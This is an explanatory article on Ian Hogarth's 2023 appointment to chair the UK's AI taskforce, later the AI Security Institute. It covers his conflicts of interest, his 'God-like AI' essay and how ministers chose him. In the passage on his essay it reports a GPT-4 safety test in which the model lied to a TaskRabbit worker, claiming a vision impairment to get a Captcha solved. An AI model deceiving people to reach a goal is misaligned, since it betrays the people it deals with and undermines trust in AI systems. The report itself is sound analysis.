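# The appointment of Ian Hogarth to chair the UK Frontier AI Taskforce in 2023

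## The taskforce and its chair in brief

In June 2023 the British government appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, to chair its new taskforce on artificial intelligence, which had an initial £100 million to spend. The choice was contentious for two reasons. In April he had published an essay in the *Financial Times* against the race to build "God-like AI", so he had already taken a public position on how dangerous the technology could become. He also held shares in AI companies whose business fell within the taskforce's work, including Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models. He agreed to sell some of his shares when he took the post, and he kept working for the venture capital fund he had co-founded. The government has since renamed the body three times, and Hogarth was still its chair late in 2026.

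### What the government set it up to do

The taskforce began as an industrial project at least as much as a safety one. The UK government launched it as the Foundation Model Taskforce in a press release of 24 April 2023, *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*. A foundation model is a general-purpose AI system, such as those behind ChatGPT, that is trained on a very large body of data and that users can adapt to many tasks. Ministers wanted Britain to have "sovereign" capability in such models. They did not define the word closely, but they tied it to public services that could use the technology and to a country that could compete in it. The £100 million was to go into "foundation model infrastructure and public service procurement", and ministers expected the first pilots in public services within six months. The taskforce would also help steer the roughly £900 million that the Budget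 had set aside for a new supercomputer and a computing facility for AI research. *UK splashes £100M on designated AI taskforce* (The Next Web, 2023) likewise described a body for boosting the country's sovereignty and competitiveness.

When the taskforce launched, Michelle Donelan, then technology secretary, said the greatest capability Britain could develop was in the "safety and reliability" of AI systems. Her reason was that people and businesses would not adopt a technology they did not trust.

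By 18 June the emphasis had moved to safety research. In *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, the UK government made this a key focus for the coming months, ahead of the first global summit on AI safety, which Britain would host that autumn. The taskforce would study the risks of AI and inform work on international "guardrails", such as shared safety and security standards. It also kept its earlier purpose. In June the government still promised to build up British capability in foundation models, and in September ministers told the UK Parliament, in *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023), that the taskforce would deliver uses of frontier models in the public sector. Hogarth therefore took over a body that might buy from AI companies and would also examine their products, and either role could raise questions about a chair's shareholdings.

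The taskforce's name changed to reflect its shift towards safety. On 7 September 2023 the government renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce, to acknowledge its role in evaluating risk from "frontier AI", the most capable general-purpose models of the day. In November 2023 Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced its successor, the AI Safety Institute, which became the AI Security Institute in February 2025 under a Labour government. Kyle (2025), the technology secretary who made the change, told the chair of the Commons science committee that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks and fraud. Hogarth insisted that the institute's focus "from the start has been on security" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). His claim is defensible for the institute, but it poorly describes the taskforce that ministers launched in April 2023,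 with its pilots and procurement budget.

The funding also grew. In May 2026, The Indian Express reported in *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* that the institute had £360 million in government backing and roughly 100 staff.

### What it could decide, and what it could not

The taskforce could matter to an AI company most plainly through its spending. A contract for a public service pilot brings in revenue, and having the government as a customer also helps a young company attract others. Access to publicly funded computing power is valuable too, because computing is among the largest costs of building a model. In June the government said that the taskforce would have "the same agility and delegated authority" as the Vaccine Taskforce, which had secured Britain's Covid-19 vaccines, so that Hogarth and his colleagues could make decisions quickly. Delegated authority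 lets a body make decisions within agreed limits without going back to ministers each time.

Hogarth shared control of the taskforce's spending with a team of civil servants, who worked beside the researchers under a senior official in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), the ministry that housed the taskforce. That official reported to the permanent secretary, the ministry's most senior civil servant, who as accounting officer answers to Parliament for its spending. Neither the June announcement nor the September statement sets out which decisions the chair could take by himself, so it is hard to judge how far a private interest of his could have influenced any particular contract.

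The taskforce's research could help or hurt a company even if no money changed hands. Its job was to test what models can do, including dangerous things, and a government laboratory's public findings can influence what people think of a model. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it withheld from the public because it feared the model's skill at finding security flaws. The institute published its own test results six days later, and security experts cited them widely, according to The Indian Express. Research could also benefit firms that sell safety tools, if government researchers came to treat a certain kind of tool as necessary. The government seems to have recognised this, since the sales Hogarth agreed to in June 2023 covered makers of "foundation model safety tools" as well as companies building the models.

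AI companies had promised the taskforce "early or priority access" to their models for research and safety purposes. Anyone who sees a model before its release learns how good it is, where it fails and perhaps when it will come out, all of which rivals and investors would like to know. Another worry, then, is that a chair who also works in venture capital might use this knowledge elsewhere, even if he never takes a decision that favours anyone.

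Advice was the least tangible of the taskforce's powers but possibly the most important, because it could indirectly affect the whole industry. The taskforce reported directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary. By September 2023 ministers were also drawing on its expertise for a new central unit in DSIT that would monitor AI risks and look for gaps in regulation. Matt Clifford, the prime minister's representative for the summit, joined as vice-chair to connect the taskforce's work with the summit preparations. One of the summit's stated objectives was to settle what safety measures individual companies should take.

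The taskforce could not license or forbid AI models. Ministers dealt with regulation separately. A white paper in March 2023 had proposed five principles for governing AI, and existing regulators, such as the competition authority and the medicines agency, were starting to act on them in their own fields. The companies' promise of early access was voluntary.

The institute inherited the same limits. Unlike a regulator, it does not approve or ban models, as Eastern Eye noted in August 2026 in *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours of Advanced AI*. A month later Anthropic declined to submit its latest model for testing, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). Access to new American models resumed in October, after British lobbying against a White House ban, according to LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences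 'likely, if not inevitable', minister warns*. In the speech LBC covered, the AI minister also promised stronger protections. But in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI and society, saw "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers" in his plans.

These limits restricted the harm that a chair with a conflict of interest could have done. Hogarth could not have kept a competitor's model off the market. But the taskforce could see models only when their makers agreed, so it had a reason to stay on good terms with them, regardless of who chaired it or what shares the chair owned.

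### Hogarth's career and the trouble with it

Hogarth studied engineering at Cambridge and specialised in machine learning, the branch of computing in which programs learn from data. In 2007 he and two friends founded Songkick, a concert service, and he was joint chief executive after it merged with a ticket seller in 2015. He has invested in more than 50 AI businesses since 2014. Since 2018 he and the investor Nathan Benaich have written the *State of AI* report, an annual survey of progress in the field. In 2018 he also published "AI Nationalism", an essay on how machine learning might reshape relations between states. He also held a visiting professorship at University College London.

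In 2021 Hogarth co-founded Plural, a fund that invests in young companies. According to ITPro's *Who is Ian Hogarth, the UK's new leader for AI safety?*, Plural raises capital for "the unemployables", its term for experienced founders who want to strike out on their own, and he had reportedly backed more than 40 start-ups through the firm.

Hogarth invested both as an angel investor and as a general partner in a venture fund, and the difference matters for what happened in 2023. An angel investor puts personal money into a young company, usually in return for shares that are hard to sell until someone buys the company or it joins a stock exchange. A general partner manages a venture fund, helping to choose what it buys, mostly with other people's money, and normally takes a share of the profits. An angel investor who enters public life can end his interest in a company by selling his shares,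 if he can find a buyer. A general partner who stays in his job still has an interest in whatever the fund owns, including companies it buys later.

A conflict of interest is a private interest that could affect how someone carries out a public duty, or could appear to. Officials distinguish between actual, potential and perceived conflicts. For example, a school governor's sister might own a catering company. If she has bid for a contract that the governors are awarding tonight, the conflict is actual. If the school will not need a new caterer until next year, the conflict is potential. If she sold the company last month and the parents have not heard, they may still suspect the governor of favouring it. This perceived conflict can damage their trust in the decision even though nobody in the family stands to gain. The governor has done nothing wrong in any of these cases. The usual remedies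 are to declare the interest, stand aside from the decision (recusal) or give the interest up (divestment).

When it announced Hogarth's appointment, the government said that he and DSIT had a responsibility to identify and address any "actual, potential or perceived" interests that might conflict with his public duties, and that he had agreed to a series of measures, including divestments. In the same announcement, it recommended him for his "strong commercial experience and connections across the AI sector". The connections that qualified him for the post also made the safeguards necessary.

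### Timeline

- Mid-April 2023: Hogarth publishes his essay on "God-like AI" in the *Financial Times*.
- 24 April 2023: The government launches the Foundation Model Taskforce with an initial £100 million. Matt Clifford advises on its development until it has a chair.
- 12–18 June 2023: Hogarth takes up the post, and the government announces it on 18 June. DSIT's register of his interests, the UK government's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* (2025), has his first term starting on 12 June, but also a reference to his appointment on 14 June, the day his agreement on conflicts took effect.
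- 7 September 2023: The taskforce becomes the Frontier AI Taskforce.
- November 2023: Britain hosts the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. Sunak announces the AI Safety Institute, with Hogarth as chair.
- February 2025: The institute becomes the AI Security Institute.
- 9 December 2025: Hogarth's term ends, going by the register as it stood in February 2025. He evidently stayed on, because the AI Security Institute still listed him as chair on its website in June 2026.
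- August 2026: Henry de Zoete, a government adviser who had helped to set up the institute, becomes its director. By this time the government has scrapped DSIT, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026).
- 23 September 2026: The government names Jade Leung, the institute's chief technology officer, as its vice-chair. The Cabinet Office, in *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), also made her security adviser to an "AI Taskforce", which is a separate body from the one Hogarth took over in 2023.
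- 24 October 2026: The government promises the institute a further £120 million, as reported in The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.
- November 2026: Anthropic floats on the Nasdaq stock exchange. The Turkish broadcaster NTV, in *İngiltere hükümetindeki görevi için hissesini satmıştı. Milyonlarca doları kaçırdı* (2026), still describes Hogarth as the institute's chair and puts the cost to him of having sold his shares in 2023 at $10 million or more.
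- 30 November 2026: The institute publishes a letter from its directors to the prime minister, Andy Burnham: de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*. Burnham then commits himself to pushing for major safeguards before the G20 summit that Britain will host in November 2027, according to The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*

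## The April 2023 essay warning of "God-like AI"

Hogarth published his essay in the *Financial Times* on 13 April 2023, eleven days before the government launched the taskforce and two months before he became its chair. He argued that a few private companies were racing to build a technology that could destroy humanity, without knowing how to make it safe, and that governments should slow them down. He wrote as an insider and acknowledged that when he blamed "they", he really meant "we".

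Hogarth began the essay with a dinner in February 2023 at an AI researcher's flat in London. He asked one of the guests how far off "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) was, meaning a computer system that can produce new scientific knowledge and do any task a human can. The guest replied that it was possible "from now onwards". Hogarth asked whether the guest shouldn't be warning people. The guest seemed to him troubled by the question but carried along by the pace of the work. At home, Hogarth thought of his four-year-old son and grew angry that a small group of companies could make decisions affecting all life on Earth without democratic oversight. Al-Sibai opened *Machine Learning Investor Warns AI Is Becoming Like a God* with this story. The guest's answer is weak evidence that AGI is near, since it is one unnamed person's guess, and Hogarth conceded that other estimates ranged from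 a decade to half a century or more.

Hogarth then replaced the term AGI with "God-like AI", because he thought a three-letter acronym hid the enormity of the technology. He meant a superintelligent computer that learns and develops by itself, understands its surroundings without supervision and can transform the world around it. This is much more than the AGI that the dinner guest had been asked about, since a machine could match people at every task without being superintelligent. Hogarth linked the two at the very end of the essay, where he predicted that someone would eventually remove humans from the process by which AI learns, and that the system could then improve itself without limit. He asserted this step more than he argued for it. He did recognise that much of the disagreement about AI comes down to whether AGI, when it arrives, will be God-like or merely "human level".

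On an online forum devoted to AI risk, one reader who liked the essay complained that the phrase "God-like AI" was sensationalist and gave critics an easy target, while another defended it as short and accurate.

### Why the laboratories were racing

Hogarth described the race mainly as a contest between DeepMind and OpenAI. DeepMind, founded in London in 2010 and bought by Google in 2014, had "fired the starting gun". OpenAI followed in 2015 as a non-profit rival and became a for-profit company in 2019. The founders of both had known about the danger from the start. Shane Legg of DeepMind called AI the "number one risk for this century" in 2011, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in early 2023 that the bad case was "lights out for all of us".

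Hogarth drew on conversations with industry leaders and their public statements to give three motives for why people who believed this carried on. They sincerely thought that success would be hugely good for humanity. They had persuaded themselves that the outcome would be better for everyone if their own organisation controlled the technology. They also wanted to be remembered for it, and here he quoted the physicist Freeman Dyson on the "glitter" that nuclear weapons have for a scientist.

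The second motive best explains why there is a race. If each founder trusts himself more than his rivals, fear of the technology becomes a reason to build it first. Anthropic seems to fit this pattern. Former OpenAI researchers founded it with safety as a declared aim, but Hogarth still placed it in the same race as the others. Readers could not check his private conversations, so they had to take his account of these people's psychology largely on trust.

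Money sped up the race to build AGI. Hogarth wrote that DeepMind, then the only AGI start-up, received $23 million in 2012, while at least eight organisations were raising $20 billion in 2023. Governments were also contributing to the race, since AI that writes excellent software can also write cyber weapons.

Hogarth also tried to answer the common objection that China would overtake the West if the West slowed down. He thought this unlikely because the Communist party would not let a company build something more powerful than Xi Jinping, and because American and allied sanctions kept China from getting the best chips. The first reason is a guess about politics, and if it were wrong, a Western slowdown would look much riskier than he suggested.

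### His figures on computing power and alignment

Hogarth based his case for urgency on compute, the processing power used to train a model. He wrote that it had increased by a factor of 100 million in ten years. For the longer history, he used a graph from *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022), for which Sevilla, Heim and colleagues collected data on 123 milestone systems. They found that training compute had doubled about every six months since around 2010, and about every 20 months before that.

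Doubling every six months gives 20 doublings in a decade, or about millionfold growth, a hundredth of what Hogarth claimed. He did not show how he reached his number, but he may have been comparing an ordinary model of 2013 with the largest models of 2023. Sevilla and colleagues found that from late 2015 a few large companies began training models with roughly a hundred times more compute than others used. Their data ended before GPT-4, which OpenAI released a month before the essay.

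The discrepancy matters little for his general point, because a millionfold increase is still extraordinary. His forecast is easier to dispute. He expected models trained in 2024 to use up to 100 times the compute of the largest models that existed when he wrote, and he inferred that governments had a window "through 2023" to take control. If compute doubles every six months, a hundredfold increase takes more than three years. Compute for the very largest models in the study doubled more slowly, about every ten months, although Sevilla and colleagues had data on only 16 of them and warned that the slowdown might be noise.

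Hogarth worried that more compute gave large models abilities nobody had designed. "We don't really program them — we grow them," he wrote. GPT-3.5 had scored in the bottom tenth on the bar exam and GPT-4 in the top tenth. He also described a safety test in which testers told GPT-4 to get a worker on the hiring site TaskRabbit to solve a Captcha, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. When the worker asked if it was a robot, the model claimed to have a vision impairment. Because testers had assigned the task, the episode is evidence that the model could deceive someone to reach a goal, but much weaker evidence that it would adopt such a goal by itself.

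He contrasted this growth with the small amount of work on alignment, the research that aims to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. He wrote that fewer than 100 people worked on alignment across the core AGI laboratories, including 2% of DeepMind's staff and about 7% of OpenAI's.

These numbers came from the 2021 edition of the annual survey he wrote with Benaich. State of AI (2021) found fewer than 100 alignment researchers at seven organisations, some of them academic. It counted only those working on long-term alignment, not nearer-term safety. A year later, *State of AI Report 2022* (Benaich and Hogarth, 2022) estimated that 300 safety researchers worked at large AI laboratories, and presented this as an increase from the earlier figure. Hogarth had published this number, three times as high, only six months before the essay. He told readers that the lower figure dated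 from 2021, but used it to support the present-tense claim that the number of alignment researchers "is vanishingly small".

The newer figure probably would not have undermined the argument, since 300 people is still very few for a problem of the size he described. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, a post on an effective altruism forum, estimates that there were about 300 full-time technical safety staff in 2022 and 600 in 2025, this time across the whole field and not only the large laboratories. The count is rough, and one academic objected that it misses many people who do safety research without calling it that. The post counts 50 technical staff at the institute that Hogarth chairs, more than at any other organisation on its list.

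His best argument for caution, which did not depend on any of these numbers, was a comparison with the first nuclear test in 1945. Before the test, physicists on the Manhattan Project considered whether the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere, and they understood enough physics to show that this was almost impossible. Hogarth wrote that nobody could do the equivalent calculation for a large language model because the field was still in a "pre-scientific period". The same ignorance undermines confident predictions of extinction, but Hogarth claimed only that catastrophe was possible, and being unable to rule it out is a reason for caution.

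### The critics he answered

Hogarth reported two kinds of opposition. One came from the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), founded by Timnit Gebru, who had left Google after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. In a statement of 31 March 2023, DAIR (2023) argued that talk of powerful digital minds was hype that drew attention away from existing harms, such as worker exploitation, data theft, a flood of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few companies. It wanted regulation to force developers to disclose their training data and model designs.

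He answered that present and future harms overlap and that society should tackle both "concurrently and urgently". He thought this should not be impossible with billions of dollars flowing into the field. He had described some present harms himself, including the suicide of a Belgian man who had been talking to a chatbot. He also looked for common ground in a talk where Gebru urged developers to build well-defined systems for limited purposes and not to "attempt to build a God".

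This is a reasonable answer to someone who thinks there is only enough money or attention for one of the two problems. But Hogarth did not address DAIR's further complaint that exaggerating what AI can do misleads the public and shifts responsibility from the companies to their machines. "God-like AI" is an example of such language. Still, Hogarth blamed the companies by name and wanted governments to question their leaders, so he and Gebru were closer on who is responsible than their language suggests. They differed more over who should decide. DAIR wanted a say for the people AI systems already affect, such as gig workers and artists, while Hogarth looked mainly to governments, experts and the laboratories' own staff.

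The other opponent was Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. LeCun called people with Hogarth's concerns "doomers", whereas Hinton thought human extinction "not inconceivable" and Bengio was worried enough to call for a pause. In the essay, Hogarth reported LeCun's mockery but none of his reasons, so he did not really address the technical case that superintelligence is a long way off. The closest he came was citing the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who had warned people not to mistake a machine's performance for competence.

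Other readers were simply persuaded. An editor at Longreads, which recommends long-form journalism, praised the essay's expertise and its "frank and unexpectedly personal perspective".

### From a six-month pause to "The Island"

By the time the essay appeared, Hogarth had signed the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter that called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It said governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. Hogarth called the letter a valuable first step that would buy time to make the systems safe.

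Hogarth admitted that the letter had itself become controversial. Some of the signatures were fake, and some researchers whose work it cited rejected its message. One of them, Margaret Mitchell, complained in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that it was unclear what "more powerful than GPT4" meant. The pause never happened, and six months after the letter its organiser, Max Tegmark, told The Guardian (2023) that executives had kept going because they were locked in a "race to the bottom". This fits Hogarth's view that the companies could not stop by themselves, even if some of their leaders wanted to.

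In the essay, Hogarth called for more than a pause. He proposed two regimes for AI, modelled on those in biology. Regulators could treat narrowly useful AI like new drugs, which they approve one at a time after clinical trials. He placed God-like AI in the same category as research that makes viruses more dangerous, which governments control much more tightly and have at times halted altogether.

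Hogarth illustrated the stricter regime with a thought experiment he called "The Island". Experts trying to build God-like AI would work in one highly secure facility, cut off from outside networks. Every other attempt would be illegal. A system could leave the island for commercial use only once it was "provably safe". He cited the precedent of Cern, the European particle physics laboratory, which governments run jointly and without a profit motive.

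Hogarth had just argued that nobody could demonstrate in advance what a large model would do. If so, nothing could have met the condition for leaving the island in 2023, and the plan would have amounted to a commercial ban of unknown length. Cern is also an imperfect precedent, because governments did not have to take particle physics away from companies that were already spending billions on it. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, later gave a related reason why the idea has made little headway. He wrote in *My recent lecture at Berkeley* that a "CERN for AI" still lacked a detailed plan that dealt with feasibility and the incentives of companies and states.

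Concentrating the work in one place also carries risks. In July 2023, Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the research group fast.ai, argued against strict licensing and surveillance of AI models in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, warning that such rules would concentrate power in unsustainable ways and could make society less safe (Howard, 2023). His worry about licensing applies with more force to the Island, whose managers would control the only legal route to the most powerful technology in the world. Hogarth would presumably reply that a few companies were about to hold that power anyway, and that an intergovernmental body would at least be accountable to someone.

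Two of his proposals needed less invention. The first was to regulate access to frontier hardware, the advanced chips on which developers train the largest models. Chips are physical, so a government can track them more easily than it can judge what software can do. Keep the Future Human, a later proposal, builds on the same reasoning to recommend a hard cap on the computation used for any one system.

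Hogarth's second proposal was for governments to hold hearings and question AI leaders under oath. He wanted officials to ask when the leaders expected to build God-like AI, what security problems they had found in their current models and why they were confident of achieving alignment. He also wanted independent experts to cross-examine them. He urged people inside the laboratories to ask their bosses these questions, and suggested the leading companies coordinate more closely or even merge.

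The taskforce could do almost none of this, since it had no power to summon witnesses, ration chips or forbid research. Its original purpose also partly conflicted with the essay, because ministers wanted Britain to have its own foundation models and Hogarth had listed the ambitions of states among the causes of the race. The taskforce came closest to the essay's aims on access to models. Hogarth had complained that only private companies could examine models in their raw form, before safety training, with no oversight from governments or academics. The companies' promise of early access partly addressed this complaint, and the taskforce's research budget provided public funding for safety work, which the pause letter had called for.

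By late 2026 no government had adopted the Island or prohibited superintelligence, though more than 134,000 people had signed a 2025 Future of Life Institute statement calling for a prohibition. The other two proposals have partial counterparts. The American chip sanctions that Hogarth mentioned restrict frontier hardware, but they target China, not American laboratories, and Altman testified under oath to a US Senate subcommittee in May 2023.

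Hogarth wanted his version of Cern to take the competition out of AI. The comparison with Cern has lasted better than that plan. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, has promised a European AI research council that would pool resources as Cern does, but in the passage that the Centre for Future Generations' *CERN for AI* quotes, she wanted it so that Europe could become "a global leader in AI innovation".

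### What he promised about his own money

Hogarth said early in the essay that he was an angel investor in some of the field's pioneers. He named Anthropic, which he described as one of the best-funded start-ups in generative AI, and Helsing, a European company that makes AI for defence. Near the end, he called himself a "small shareholder" in Anthropic. His personal website lists a few more of his investments, including the medical company Kheiron and the events platform Hopin.

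Hogarth disclosed the interest most relevant to his argument in the essay itself. He did not say how many shares he had or what they were worth. "Small" presumably meant a small fraction of the company, but in a highly valued company that can still be a lot of money for one person.

Hogarth credited Anthropic with having 42% of its team on alignment in 2021, a figure from his own survey. But he wrote that it was "locked in the same race", and he supported significant regulation and a practical plan to turn companies like it into a Cern-like organisation. An investor who only wanted to raise the value of his shares would probably not have proposed taking the profit out of the business, although calling a company's product potentially God-like can also advertise it, which was roughly DAIR's complaint about the industry.

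He then said he planned to keep investing in start-ups that worked on alignment and safety or were developing "narrowly useful AI", but that he could "no longer invest in those that further contribute to this dangerous race".

Anthropic was the clearest case the pledge covered. Hogarth had just said that the company was in the race, so if it had raised money the following month, he could not have bought more shares without breaking his word. But the pledge applied only to new investments, so he could keep the shares he already owned and profit from them. He did not commit to selling them until he took the government post.

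Other cases were less clear, because Hogarth did not define what it meant to contribute to the race. A start-up that sells data or software to OpenAI helps it build larger models, even if the start-up trains none of its own. Hogarth also did not say whether Helsing contributed to the race. Military AI may be narrow in the technical sense, but he had listed military uses among the pressures on states to compete.

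The pledge still allowed him to invest in AI safety, which made sense given his complaint that other investors would not fund alignment. Such investments could look like a conflict of interest once he chaired a public body concerned with AI safety, because companies selling safety tools stood to gain if governments took the risks more seriously. Nothing in the essay suggests he wrote it with such a post in mind.

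Hogarth mentioned his venture fund, Plural, in the essay, but he made the pledge in the first person singular. He did not say whether it bound his partners at the fund, or what he would do if they wanted to back a company that he could not.

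## How Hogarth was chosen and on what terms

Hogarth's post was a direct ministerial appointment, so ministers did not have to advertise it or compare him with other applicants. The public still does not know who first suggested him, or whether ministers seriously considered anyone else.

### The seven weeks before he took the post

The taskforce had no chair when the government launched it on 24 April 2023. On 24 May, Sunak met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic in Downing Street. According to TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), they began by politely discussing what AI could do for the British economy, and then Sunak surprised his visitors by saying he wanted to talk about the risks. He invited them to the summit Britain was planning and got each of them to agree to let the government examine new models before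 release.

Two people who knew about the meeting told TIME that Sunak wanted to know why the three men had signed a declaration that AI was as risky as pandemics or nuclear war. This was presumably the one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, but the Center published it on 30 May, six days after the meeting. Perhaps the three had signed it early and Sunak had heard, or perhaps TIME's sources confused two events when recalling them more than a year later. Sunak and his visitors did discuss existential threats in May. The statement was still in the news when Hogarth got the job, and UKTN's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to chair AI taskforce* (2023) quoted it.

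In early June, around the time of Sunak's talks with President Biden in Washington, the government announced that it would host the summit in the autumn, which gave the taskforce a deadline. On 11 June, Sky News' *Sunak eyes Songkick founder to chair government's AI taskforce* (2023) named Hogarth as a leading candidate. A Whitehall source said he had emerged as the frontrunner "in recent days", but a government insider warned that the appointment could still fall through. Officially, recruitment "remains ongoing". DSIT dates Hogarth's first term from 12 June, the day Sunak said at London Tech Week that the three companies had promised "early or priority access" to their models.

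Sunak had therefore secured the promise of access before Hogarth, who owned shares in one of the three companies, became chair. But the promise was vague, and officials spent the following weeks working out what it meant. They asked for the models' weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training and a company's most valuable intellectual property. The companies refused, and the government dropped the request once officials realised they could run their tests through a chat interface. Hogarth was chair during these talks, but TIME does not say whether he took part.

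On 13 June, a day after Hogarth's term began, the former Labour prime minister Tony Blair and the former Conservative leader William Hague called for a much more powerful taskforce. *A New National Purpose* (Blair and Hague, 2023) argued that its chair should report directly to the prime minister and that the taskforce "must be shielded from typical Whitehall processes". They wanted it to hire its own team and be exempt from the Treasury's usual spending tests. Five days later the government announced that Hogarth would report directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary.

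The government was probably not acting on Blair and Hague's advice. Hogarth was already the frontrunner before their report came out, and five days is very little time to redesign a reporting line. More likely, people in and around government had been discussing the same ideas for some time. Blair and Hague did not propose a candidate or recommend a way of choosing one.

### Who put his name forward

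Matt Clifford, an entrepreneur who then chaired the government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, was the outside adviser closest to the taskforce before it had a chair. In April the government described him as advising on the taskforce's development, although CogX, which runs a technology festival, called him the taskforce's interim chair for a short period. Clifford said he had advised on creating the taskforce, and he welcomed Hogarth's appointment. He was probably asked his opinion of the candidates, but there is no public evidence that he proposed Hogarth or helped to choose him.

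It is unclear which minister chose Hogarth. DSIT calls him a direct appointee of the technology secretary, who in June 2023 was Chloe Smith, covering Michelle Donelan's maternity leave. But the programme note for the BBC's *Can the UK be an AI superpower?* described him as having been "asked by the Prime Minister" to take the job. Both could be true, since a prime minister can choose someone whom another minister then formally appoints. Sunak probably at least approved the choice, because he was interested in AI and Hogarth would report to him.

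The evidence that ministers had other people in mind is weak. Sky News wrote of a "frontrunner" but named no rivals, and the government referred to a "recruitment process", which could mean anything from a round of interviews to a few telephone calls.

It is similarly unclear what part Hogarth's essay played in his appointment. When the government announced the appointment, it praised his annual *State of AI* report, his companies and his industry connections, but did not mention the essay. Ministers almost certainly knew about the essay, and its warnings fitted the questions Sunak had asked in May. They may have chosen Hogarth because of it, or they may have wanted a well-connected investor and been willing to tolerate his opinions.

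### What ministers could leave out

Ministers normally fill senior posts at public bodies through open competition. The Governance Code on Public Appointments sets the rules, and an independent watchdog, the Commissioner for Public Appointments, checks that ministries follow them.

The competition starts with a public advertisement. For example, the Met Office (2026) advertised for someone to chair its security committee, a job that DSIT sponsored. Applicants could see that it took 27 days a year, paid £20,000 and lasted three years, and they had just over six weeks to apply. A panel with at least one independent member then reads the applications and interviews a shortlist. The panel also asks about conflicts of interest and tells the minister which candidates are good enough to appoint. The minister normally chooses one of them.

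For some of the most important posts, a committee of MPs questions the minister's preferred candidate in public. The committee cannot veto the candidate, but a minister who ignores its objections has to defend the decision. The Cabinet Office's *Pre appointment scrutiny by House of Commons select committees* (2026) gives ministries guidance on these hearings.

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology has used this system for other posts. It told candidates for the Information Commission, the data protection regulator, that the Commissioner for Public Appointments regulated the post. In *Public appointments*, a 2025 letter to the technology secretary, MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee agreed to question future candidates for the Commission's chair.

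A minister making a direct appointment can skip all of these steps. The minister may still interview several people or ask officials for advice, but need not publish anything about it, and the Commissioner does not regulate the choice. The Commissioner's powers cover only posts on an official list, which would not normally include the head of a new team inside a ministry.

Some rules still applied to Hogarth. DSIT requires its appointees to declare private interests under a code of conduct for board members of public bodies, and he agreed measures on his interests with the permanent secretary. These rules govern appointees' conduct once in the job and do not involve assessing whether Hogarth was the best person for it.

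DSIT makes many direct appointments. In a written answer to Parliament, the minister Ian Murray listed 20 people who held such posts in December 2025 (Murray (2025), in *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology*). Many of the jobs were small. Three "AI Ambassadors", for example, were each to work two days a year. Skipping a full competition is easier to justify for a job that small than for the chair of a body with £100 million to spend and a promise of access to unreleased AI models.

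### Speed against comparison

The best reason for appointing Hogarth directly was the approaching summit. Another DSIT appointment suggests how long a competition might have taken. The minister Kanishka Narayan told Parliament that the government had found a managing partner for its Sovereign AI Fund through a three-month competition with five stages and more than 60 candidates (Narayan, 2026, *Sovereign AI Fund*). That was a civil service job, and ministers played no part in filling it, so the comparison is rough. But if ministers had begun a competition of that length when they announced the summit in early June, they would not have had a chair until early September, less than two months before the delegates arrived.

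The government could have started sooner, though, because it knew in April that the taskforce needed a chair. A three-month competition beginning at the launch would have ended in late July, about six weeks after Hogarth took up the post and more than three months before the summit. The chosen candidate might have needed time to leave another job or resolve conflicts of interest, so the delay could have been longer. Still, the deadline that made an open competition impractical in June did not exist when ministers first decided how to fill the post.

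Ministers could also have made a short appointment to cover the summit and then held a competition. DSIT did something like this in 2024. The minister Feryal Clark told Parliament that it had appointed an interim chair of Building Digital UK, its broadband agency, for six months (Clark (2024), in *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology*). Hogarth's first term was three times as long and ran for more than a year after the summit.

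Blair and Hague would probably have had little patience with this. They proposed that AI specialists from industry spend a year working in government, and accepted that a code of conduct was needed to limit regulatory capture, in which a public body comes to serve the industry it should oversee. But they insisted that the code must not be onerous, because "months-long processes and extensive paperwork trails are the enemy". They were right that AI was moving faster than Whitehall, but a competition to choose one chair takes little work compared with the business cases and procurement rules that slow down a public body every week.

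The main objection to the direct appointment is that nobody outside government can compare Hogarth with the alternatives. This matters more for him than for most appointees because of his shares. If another candidate had known as much about AI and had no investments in it, ministers could have avoided much of the problem that the conflict agreement tried to manage. If no such candidate existed, they had a good answer to anyone who objected to his investments. The public cannot tell which was true without a record of the search.

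There may have been few suitable candidates. Blair and Hague wrote that only a small group of people, mostly in private laboratories, had the experience needed to develop AI, and that senior professors were often some distance from the latest work. Anyone in that group was likely to have a salary, shares or friends in the industry. An open competition might therefore have ended with Hogarth, or with someone with even closer ties to AI companies. However, the chair did not necessarily have to be an expert in building AI. A former regulator or a senior scientist from another field could have chaired the taskforce and hired the experts.

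Hogarth recruited staff more openly than ministers had recruited him. After the government announced his appointment, he asked AI specialists and safety researchers around the world to get in touch. The forum post *UK foundation model task force expression of interest* passed his appeal on to effective altruists, with a link to a form. "We have £100m to spend on AI safety," Hogarth wrote, a narrower purpose than ministers had given the money in April.

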